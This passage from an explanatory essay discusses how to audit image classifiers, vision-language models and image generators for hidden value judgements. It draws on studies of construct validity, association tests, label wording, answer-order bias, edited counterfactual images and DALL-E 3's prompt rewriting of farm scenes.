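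One of their examples is software that American health systems used to find the patients who would benefit most from extra care. Many such programs estimated patients' needs from the cost of their care, but cost also depends on access to care. Black patients had much lower past costs than white patients with comparable needs, and only 18% of the patients one program selected were Black. A recognition rate has a similar weakness as a measure of squeamishness, because it also depends on how well the classifier can see the object.

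*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) distinguishes two ways a measure can go wrong. Construct-irrelevant variance means something other than the construct affects the score, as hidden texture does here. Construct underrepresentation means the score covers too little of the construct. For example, squeamish people avoid dirty things, clean them and think less of their owners, but an object-naming test measures none of these reactions.

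A measure can also be unreliable, meaning that repeating it gives different answers. Jacobs and Wallach mention a respected teacher whose score from a statistical model was 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. *Undesirable Biases in NLP* (2022) explains why it helps to know whether a test is unreliable or invalid. An unreliable test may rest on a sound idea and need better items, while an invalid one may still be a good measure of something else. An image audit can look perfectly reliable if the auditor reruns the same files, so a proper repetition uses new photographs.

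Research on language models has the same difficulties on a larger scale. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) cites a review of 445 benchmarks, or standard tests for comparing models. More than half had no definition of what they measured or a contested one, and nearly half came with no argument or evidence that they measured it. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) lists checks that would help, including whether the tasks cover all the important aspects of what the benchmark is meant to measure, and whether the results correlate with tests of similar things but not with other tests. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) applies the correlation check to 56 benchmarks. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) argues that such checks need formal models of how a score relates to the underlying ability.

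For an image audit, a simple model of this kind is

gap(m, c) = λ(c) × θ(m) + error,

where θ(m) is one number for classifier m, its general sensitivity to dirt, and λ(c) is how strongly that sensitivity shows in class c. If classifiers with large gaps for muddy boots also have large gaps for greasy pans, a single θ per classifier will fit well, and it makes sense to speak of one tendency. The auditor should then compare θ with the same classifiers' losses on blurred photographs of clean objects. If the two correlate almost perfectly, the audit has measured how easily each classifier fails on difficult pictures, and dirt is only one way to make a picture difficult.

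A model of this kind can't settle what a contested word means. Jacobs and Wallach discuss COMPAS, a program that rates how likely defendants are to commit further crimes. Critics called it unfair because it wrongly rated Black defendants as high risk more often than white ones. Its maker called it fair because a high rating meant the same probability of reoffending for both groups. Jacobs and Wallach argue that the two sides disagreed about what fairness is, and that presenting this as a dispute about mathematics hid the real disagreement from the people affected. Auditors who disagree about whether an unthinking classifier can have values are in much the same position, and more test images won't resolve their disagreement.

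### Do other measures agree?

If a classifier treats dirty things as bad, tests that don't depend on its labels should show it too. One candidate is Steed and Caliskan's association test. It adapts a psychological test that measures how quickly people sort words or pictures into paired categories. People tend to sort faster when flowers, rather than insects, share a category with pleasant things.

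The version for models uses the list of numbers into which a network turns each picture. For a picture w, the test calculates

s(w) = mean similarity to pleasant pictures − mean similarity to unpleasant pictures,

where similarity is the cosine of the angle between two lists. The effect size d is the difference between the average s for flowers and for insects, divided by the standard deviation of s over both. An auditor could put clean and dirty mugs in place of flowers and insects.

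Steed and Caliskan tested two networks trained on ImageNet without labels. They found 8 of the 15 human biases they tried in at least one network, including an association of white people with tools and Black people with weapons. But the networks often disagreed. For flowers and insects, d was 1.69 in one network and 0.34 in the other. For light and dark skin, d was 1.26 in one and −0.19 in the other, based on only seven pictures of each. Steed and Caliskan caution that a positive result shows only an association between those particular sets of pictures, and that it extends to the concepts only if the pictures represent them well.

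Sirotkin and colleagues then found a more serious problem: the test still detected many biases in untrained networks with random settings. For 13 of these biases, they shuffled the pixels of the pictures that stood for the two groups, turning them into coloured noise, and 11 remained. They attribute this to pleasant pictures tending to be bright and unpleasant ones dark, which makes any set of bright pictures seem to have pleasant associations. Steed and Caliskan had checked how often random groupings of their pictures gave a false alarm, and the rate was about what chance predicts. That check can't detect a difference in brightness between the groups, because random grouping removes it. Dirty mugs are usually darker than clean ones, so an auditor who uses this test should also run it on an untrained network and on shuffled pictures.

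Different versions of the test can also give conflicting results for a single model. *Joint Vision-Language Social Bias Removal for CLIP* (2024) measured the association between gender and science in CLIP, once with text and once with images. The text version found a large, significant effect, while the image version found a much smaller, non-significant one in the opposite direction. If both were good measures of the same underlying bias, their results should at least point in the same direction.

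Further evidence comes from *Affectless Visual Machines Explain a Majority of Variance in Human Visual Affect* (Graham, Conwell and colleagues, 2024). The researchers took 180 networks trained only on visual tasks and fitted a linear formula to predict, from each network's internal numbers, how beautiful, pleasant and arousing people rated pictures. The networks accounted for 53% of the explainable variation in ratings on average, and the best accounted for 72%. Untrained networks did worse, so brightness alone doesn't explain the result. Among networks trained on different tasks, those trained to recognise objects and scenes did best.

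A network can therefore contain a lot of information about what people find pleasant without being trained on it. This makes it quite plausible that a classifier links dirt with unpleasantness. But the formula that predicts pleasantness was fitted to people's ratings, and the study doesn't show that a network uses this information when it labels a picture. An auditor could test this by removing the information. If h is the list of numbers for a picture and v is the direction, scaled to length 1, along which predicted pleasantness rises, then h − (h · v)v is the same list without that component. If the gap for dirty objects shrinks when the classifier works from the altered lists, but not when the auditor removes a random direction instead, the classifier's labels depend on something like pleasantness.

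*Probing Human-Machine Perceptual Alignment with Semantically Ambiguous Images* measures the position of a decision boundary directly. The researchers had an image generator blend the descriptions "a duck" and "a rabbit" in varying proportions, from 30% to 70% rabbit, and made 300 pictures. People and eight classifiers judged which animal each picture showed. The researchers then fitted the curve

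P(rabbit) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(α − α₀))),

where α is the proportion of rabbit, α₀ is the proportion at which both answers are equally likely, and β is how sharply the answers change there. The human boundary was closer to the even mixture. The classifiers tended to switch to "rabbit" while the description was still mostly duck, and most of them switched more sharply than people did.

The researchers call this a rabbit bias, but no one would take it to mean that classifiers value rabbits. A shifted boundary is thus fairly ordinary, and a shift between socially charged categories needs to be compared with shifts like this one. The study also leaves open whether the shift comes from the classifiers' training or from the generated pictures.

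The method could still provide better evidence of a value than a recognition gap does. An auditor could blend "a mug" with "broken crockery" and find where people who throw damaged things away and people who repair them each draw the boundary between the two. If the groups draw it in different places and the classifier's boundary is close to one group's, its labels match one side of a demonstrated disagreement. The comparison cannot show this if the groups draw the boundary in the same place.

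### From a measured gap to an effect in use

Some evidence suggests that a model's internal associations carry over to its behavior. *Biases Propagate in Encoder-based Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that biases in the representations of these vision-language models reappear when the models retrieve images to match a text. *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance* (2025) finds that these internal biases correlate with performance on later tasks. Neither result shows that a gap in recognizing dirty mugs will matter to anyone, because that depends on the application.

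Goyal and colleagues point out that it is especially hard to foresee how a model will be used when a company releases it as a component for other people's software. They therefore report the results of their fairness tests at several levels of confidence. One test counts how often a harmful label appears among a model's top five, first with all labels included and then with only those above a given probability. An auditor can do the same with photos of mugs. If an app shows only labels with a probability above 0.5 and the classifier is unsure about dirty mugs, the app will leave them unlabelled, and their owners won't find the photos in a search. If the classifier confidently labels them "trash can", the owners will see that label and are much more likely to take it as a judgement.

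## How does the method change for models that answer in words or make images?

An ImageNet classifier can't answer "broken mug" because that isn't on its fixed list of labels, but later models have no such list. CLIP, which matches images to text, accepts any labels the tester writes. A vision-language model answers questions about a picture in words, so the tester can ask what the object is, what condition it is in and whether it should be thrown away. With an image generator, the tester supplies the words and examines the pictures it produces. Testers can therefore raise a disputed question much more directly, but the results now depend on the wording as well as the pictures.

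### Labels the tester writes

CLIP turns a picture into a list of numbers, does the same for each label, and picks the label whose list is most similar to the picture's. Suppose a photograph of a chipped mug has a similarity of 0.26 with "a mug", 0.22 with "a bowl" and 0.27 with "broken crockery". CLIP picks "a mug" if the tester offers only the first two labels, but switches to "broken crockery" if the tester adds the third, even though the photograph and the model are the same.

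The choice of wrong labels can have a large effect on a model's score. In *Do Pre-trained Vision-Language Models Encode Object States?* (2024), Newman, Wang and colleagues showed models 25,735 frames from instructional videos in which people change an object, with ten labels to choose from for each frame. In the standard version, the wrong labels named other states of the same object or unrelated things, such as "unfrosted cake". The harder version added wrong labels close in meaning to the right one, such as "chocolate that is not melted" for a picture of melted chocolate. CLIP picked a label with the right object about 92% of the time in both versions, but its accuracy on the object's state fell from 61% to 41%.

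On 1,736 frames whose labels people had checked, PaliGemma, a model that answers in words, scored 72% at recognising states with one set of labels but only 24% with another. FLAVA, a matching model that represents the parts of a picture separately, scored about 62% with both, so which model did better depended on the set of labels used.

Some of these errors probably come from how the model processes the text rather than the picture. Newman and colleagues found that CLIP represents phrases for different states of one object, such as "whole apple" and "sliced apple", with very similar lists of numbers, so it has trouble telling them apart. An auditor who finds that CLIP can't identify worn shoes should check whether it distinguishes the phrase "worn shoe" from "new shoe".

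The auditor also has to decide what counts as recognition when the list includes both "a mug" and "a broken mug". For their object score, Newman and colleagues accept any label that names the right object. This rule suits a test of whether a chip stops a model from recognising a mug, and the state score is then a separate result.

The auditor can control for wording by writing several versions of the labels or the question in advance and using all of them on both image sets. Liu, Xiao and colleagues (2024) varied the wording in a similar way when they measured overall accuracy in *Revisiting MLLMs*. For models that answer in words, they picked one of ten equivalent question templates at random for each picture. For models like CLIP, they averaged over many phrases, including "A bright photo of the" followed by the class name. That phrase would be a poor choice for an audit of mugs, because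 sellers' photographs of intact mugs tend to be bright.

Averaging also hides how much the wording matters. If five wordings give gaps of 11, 12, 13, 14 and 2 points, the auditor should check what is odd about the last wording. If the gaps range from −10 to 25, the result depends too much on the wording to show much about chips.

### A preference for the letter B

*STATUS Bench* (Ukai, Kurita and Inoue, 2025) tested object states with matched pairs, which are closer to what an audit needs. The 404 pairs of frames came from first-person videos, and each pair showed one object in two states, such as a door slightly open and fully open. In one task, a model saw a single picture and chose between two descriptions, marked A and B, and then did the same for the other picture.

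GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model and the best of the eight models tested, was right for 64% of single pictures but got both pictures of a pair right only 33% of the time. Guessing would give 50% and 25%. Across this task and a similar one in which models matched a description to one of two pictures, 93% of the errors came from giving the same letter twice, so the models' answers often depended more on the letter than on whether the picture and description matched.

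Ukai and colleagues then required one A and one B in each pair, assigning A to the picture for which the model gave A the higher probability. Both answers were right in 74% of pairs, though guessing would now give 50%, because a single decision settles both answers. The result still suggests that the model had more information about the doors than its answers showed. An auditor who uses lettered options should ask every question in both orders.

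### Four options or a thousand

The list of options also affects how well these models seem to classify ordinary ImageNet photographs. Liu and colleagues gave models 26 options, 25 of them random wrong classes, which are easy to rule out. Qwen2-VL, an open model that answers in words, was right 97.4% of the time, almost the same as SigLIP, an improved relative of CLIP.

Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, measured how much easier lists make the task by giving GPT-4o the same 625 validation photographs, one per class, with different lists.

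| Options offered | GPT-4o's accuracy |
|---|---|
| The official class and three random ones | 99.6% |
| The official class and three that a strong classifier tends to confuse with it | 90.7% |
| All 1,000 classes | 74.7% |

GPT-4o scored 76.4% on all 31,250 validation photographs of these classes with the full list. SigLIP 2 scored 84.1%, and EVA-02, a classifier trained on ImageNet's labels, scored 90.1%. Kisel and colleagues then had trained annotators relabel the photographs, accepting several labels where several objects were visible. GPT-4o rose to 82.4% while EVA-02 barely changed, at 90.0%, narrowing the gap between them from about 14 points to 8. Part of GPT-4o's gain may come from the scoring, because any answer counted as correct for the 4.3% of photographs that showed nothing on the list. Newer models may well score higher, but the choice of options is likely to matter for them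 too.

GPT-4o gave an answer that wasn't on the list 5% of the time, and LLaVA-OneVision, another open model, did so 27% of the time. Kisel and colleagues replaced each such answer with the class whose name was closest in meaning. This is sensible for measuring accuracy, but it could turn "shards of a mug" into "coffee mug" and erase the distinction an auditor is looking for. The auditor should keep the original answers and have people sort them without seeing the pictures.

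### Dogs with five legs

A vision-language model may recognise a damaged object because it overlooks the damage. Studies of altered versions of familiar things suggest this could happen often.

Vo, Dang and colleagues (*Vision Language Models are Biased*, 2025) made pictures of dogs with five legs, birds with three and Adidas shoes with four stripes, as well as altered flags, game boards and optical illusions. Five leading models of the time answered every question about 66 unaltered pictures correctly. On the altered pictures, they averaged 17% accuracy, and 76% of their answers matched the familiar version.

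Vo and colleagues used two neutral wordings and three image sizes. Repeating each experiment five times changed the average by less than a point. Printing the subject's name, such as "Adidas", on the picture lowered accuracy by 2 to 6 points. Removing the background raised accuracy from 17% to 38%, so background remains an important confound for these models.

Later models have improved unevenly. *Seed2.0*, a page by the Chinese company ByteDance about its own models, lists scores on this test of 77.4% for Seed2.0 Pro, 50.6% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro, 28% for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and 21.4% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5.

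Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026), in *CounterCount*, ran a better-matched test with 554 pairs of generated pictures. The second picture in each pair was a copy of the first, edited to change the number of some part, such as ears or wheels. Sixteen models averaged 91.6% on the ordinary pictures and 49.5% on the edited ones, while people scored 98.9% and 97.5%. Anthropic's Sonnet 5 fell from 96.9% to 47.5%. When the models got an edited picture wrong, they gave the usual number 77% of the time.

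Wording mattered much less here than in Newman and colleagues' test. Calling a parrot an "animal" in the question changed almost nothing, and a warning that some pictures were altered raised accuracy by only 4.3 points. Letting four of the models reason before answering added 3.8 points. *Seeing What Is Actually There*, a 2026 study with a similar design, also found that errors often follow expectations, especially in counting and fashion. But its questions spelled out the usual expectation by default, so its results may partly reflect that hint.

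Models overlooked missing parts more often than extra ones, which matters most for audits of damage. Alzahrani and colleagues' models gave the usual number 64% to 67% of the time when an edit removed a part, and 22% to 36% of the time when it added one. A model might therefore call a mug without a handle "a mug" because it hasn't detected that the handle is missing. An auditor who finds no recognition gap should also ask whether the mug has a handle. The model has classified a damaged mug as a mug only if it reports that the handle is missing and still calls the object a mug.

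### Changing one attribute of a person

Auditors can also use edited pairs to test for social bias. Kathleen Fraser and Svetlana Kiritchenko published a set of parallel images in 2024 to examine gender and racial bias in vision-language models. In *VIGNETTE* (2026), Raj, Wei and colleagues found stereotypes in such models' answers, some of them subtle or surprising.

Suppose a parallel-image test pairs a picture of a man in a white coat in a hospital corridor with an edited copy that shows a woman in his place. The auditor asks the model what the person's job is. Neither picture shows whether the person is a doctor or a nurse, so there is no correct answer and no recognition rate. The auditor instead compares how often the model gives each answer for men and for women. If it answers "doctor" for 80 of 100 men and 55 of the 100 matching women, the difference is 25 percentage points.

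An image editor that changes a person's gender may also change their age or expression, or remove a stethoscope, so people need to check each pair of pictures for other differences. A model may answer more carefully when asked directly about someone's job than when given an ordinary task, so the auditor can also have it write a short description of the person or fill in a form about them, and compare what it writes for the two pictures.

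### Asking a generator for a farm

Hagendorff and colleagues found that classifiers recognise factory-farmed animals less often, and predicted that image generators would draw idyllic farms. *The erasure of intensive livestock farming in text-to-image generative AI* (Sheng, Tuyttens and von Keyserlingk, 2025) tested this prediction on DALL-E 3, the OpenAI generator then built into ChatGPT.

Before DALL-E 3 draws an image, the language model GPT-4 normally rewrites the user's request as a longer description. OpenAI added this step partly to reduce bias, for example by varying people's skin tones. The documentation for programmers describes it, but most ChatGPT users would not know that it happens. Users may be able to prevent the rewriting with a sentence OpenAI suggests, which includes the words "DO NOT add any detail, just use it AS-IS".

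Sheng and colleagues wrote 48 requests for images of dairy farms and pig farms. They used three wordings, which for dairy were "A dairy farm", "A typical dairy farm", and a request for an accurate picture of what most dairy farms look like. Each wording had one version without a location and three that named a country, and they sent every version with and without OpenAI's sentence. They generated 100 images per request, each in a separate call so that earlier requests couldn't affect later ones.

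GPT-4o labeled each of the 4,800 images as showing animals outdoors on pasture or mud, showing animals only indoors, or unclear. The first author then checked every image and corrected 4.8% of the labels. The results exclude the unclear images, which made up 8.4% of the total.

The prompt "A dairy farm" produced images of cows on pasture every time. The rewritten requests included details such as lush grass and a clear blue sky. For "A pig farm", 99% of the rewritten requests described pigs roaming outdoors. When the rewriting was blocked, 60% of the dairy images and 96% of the pig images showed animals only indoors.

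Asking for realism hardly reduced the share of outdoor scenes. With the usual rewriting, requests for a "typical" farm produced outdoor scenes in 100% of dairy images and 99% of pig images, and requests for what most farms really look like still produced them in 94% and 91%. Adding OpenAI's sentence to this last request did not stop the rewriting, but the rewritten versions were simpler and the outdoor shares fell to 77% and 81%.

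When the requests named a country and the rewriting was blocked, the results were as follows.

| What the images show | "A … farm" | "A typical … farm" | Actual share |
|---|---|---|---|
| US dairy cows with pasture | 4% | 10% | Under 3% |
| German dairy cows with pasture | 6% | 15% | 5% (projection for 2025) |
| New Zealand dairy cows with pasture | 29% | 57% | 99% |
| US pigs only indoors | 95% | 89% | 98–99% |
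| Spanish pigs only indoors | 84% | 75% | 94.9% |
| Australian pigs only indoors | 76% | 65% | About 90% |

The dairy countries are in the right order, but New Zealand's figures are far too low. The rewritten requests nearly always produced pasture, which was closer to the truth for New Zealand. DALL-E 3 was still much more realistic about most of these countries without rewriting.

This experiment indicates that most of the bias came from the rewriting step, which a separate model performed. Hagendorff and colleagues had expected it to come from training photographs. An auditor who saw only the finished images would have blamed the wrong part of the product.

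Sheng and colleagues go further and call the pastoral images disinformation, which they define as deliberate. But their evidence doesn't show intent, and they acknowledge that they can only speculate about the reasons. GPT-4 may have added the details that usually accompany farms in its training text.

The indoor and outdoor counts also miss the condition of the animals. Even the indoor images showed clean, healthy animals, and the pigs had curly tails, which farmers usually remove. In a pilot with another generator, Stable Diffusion, most images were close-ups of one to three animals and showed too little of the farm to be useful. ChatGPT also refused some requests for pictures of common practices in intensive farming, so a count of finished images can leave out the worst conditions.

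There is no obvious standard that a generator's images should match. If 60% of a country's farms keep animals indoors, a generator that always draws the most common kind would show only indoor farms. The images together would misrepresent the mix of farms, but each one would be a fair answer to a request for a typical farm. Similarly, if 100 requests for "a mug" produce no chipped ones, that is weak evidence of a view about damage, because people asked to draw a mug would hardly ever add a chip. Asking for "a mug that someone has used every day for thirty years" would be more informative.

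### Asking for the judgement itself

If a model answers in words, researchers can also ask it what matters in a picture. Abbo and Belpaeme (2025), in *Vision Language Models as Values Detectors*, generated twelve pictures of scenes at home, such as a child crying alone, a man smoking near a child, and a dog that has thrown up on the carpet. Ten were meant to involve people's values, and the other two, including one of a cat asleep in the sun, were controls.

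Fourteen researchers and professors named the relevant element of each picture, if there was one. GPT-4o and four versions of the open model LLaVA then had to "Identify what is the element that needs attention in this image", or answer "none", three times per picture. Abbo and Belpaeme kept only the first sentence of each answer and judged by hand whether it matched the most common human answer.

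The best model, the largest LLaVA, matched in 42% of cases. GPT-4o matched in 33% and the worst model in 14%. A test for differences between the five models gave a p-value of 0.077, so the ranking could be due to chance.

Abbo and Belpaeme call the agreement low, but the annotators didn't agree much with each other either. For the dog, the most common answer was that it was sick, and only 5 of the 14 annotators gave it, so they would score 36% on that picture by the same rule. For a family absorbed in their phones, the most common answer was that the image looked deformed, which reflects the quality of the generated image more than views of family life. To make the models' scores meaningful, one would need to score each annotator against the other thirteen.

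The question's wording may also have lowered the scores. It offered "none" as an option, and GPT-4o gave that answer 15 times out of 36, though it was never the most common human answer. Asking again without the option would show whether GPT-4o really found nothing important in those scenes. In some of the mismatches, the models gave better answers than the humans. Most annotators just pointed to the woman who had slipped in the bathroom, while most models expressed concern for her health.

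Asking a model for a judgement can address social questions that a recognition test can't. For example, a model may recognise every chipped mug and still recommend throwing all of them away. But the recommendation may not match what the model does in other tasks, because companies train these models to give acceptable answers. This training may be why GPT-4V rarely used insulting words for poor homes.

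The auditor can check whether the model's stated opinion matches its choices in a practical task. In one conversation, the auditor asks whether people should keep using chipped mugs. In another, the auditor shows the model the photographs and asks it to sort the contents of a kitchen into "keep", "repair" and "discard", without mentioning chips. If the model defends chipped mugs in the first conversation but discards them in the second, its opinion is a poor guide to its behaviour. If the two agree under several wordings, the case for construct validity is stronger.

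### Which controls to keep and which to add

Matched sets, control sets, written rules for choosing pictures, and picture checks by people who don't know the test's purpose all work as before. The auditor also has to add controls for the wording and the order of the options, and record the model's exact version, any hidden instructions the auditor can find out about, and whether the model reasons before it answers. Each picture should have its own conversation, because Kisel and colleagues found that accuracy depends on how many pictures a model receives at once and in what order.

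These models usually choose their words partly at random, so they can give different answers to the same question about the same picture. The auditor can ask the question five times and score the picture by the share of answers that name the object. Repeating the question reduces the effect of randomness on each picture's score, but the sample size is still the number of pictures.

Refusals need their own column in the results. Suppose a model names the bird in 78 of 100 photographs of live hens. In 100 photographs of slaughtered hens, it names the bird in 60, gives a wrong answer in 20 and refuses to answer in 20. If refusals count as failures, the gap is 18 percentage points. If they are left out, the model recognises 60 of 80 slaughtered hens, or 75%, and the gap is 3 points. The 18-point gap describes what a user would experience, while the 3-point gap is closer to what the model can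 recognise, though the refused photographs may have been the hardest.

Web-trained models may also have seen the test conditions before. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) explains why this undermines ImageNet-C, an older test that adds effects such as blur and noise to ImageNet photographs. These effects were new to classifiers trained on clean photographs, but the web collection LAION-400M already contains many blurred and noisy pictures. A model may therefore score well only because it was trained on similar pictures.

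Li and colleagues designed six artificial distortions that are rare even on the web, such as rebuilding a photograph as a mosaic of other pictures. Models' scores varied much more on these than on older tests, and the best models matched or beat the best of 19 human participants. Unfamiliar subjects can still be difficult. *What Remains OOD?* (2026) tested 37 vision-language models on concepts meant to lie outside their training. None reached 80% on the easier of two levels or 60% on the harder one.

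Worn shoes and chipped mugs are common online, so a web-trained model that recognises them may have learned from many examples. That possibility weakens a claim that the model can handle conditions it has never seen, though it doesn't affect a description of the model's behaviour.

It is a more serious problem if the training data contains the test photographs themselves, especially if it contains more from one set than the other. Shops reuse the same pictures of intact mugs on many websites, while a picture of someone's chipped mug may appear only once. The model could do better on the intact mugs because it has seen those exact photographs. Taking new photographs for both sets and keeping them offline until the test avoids this.
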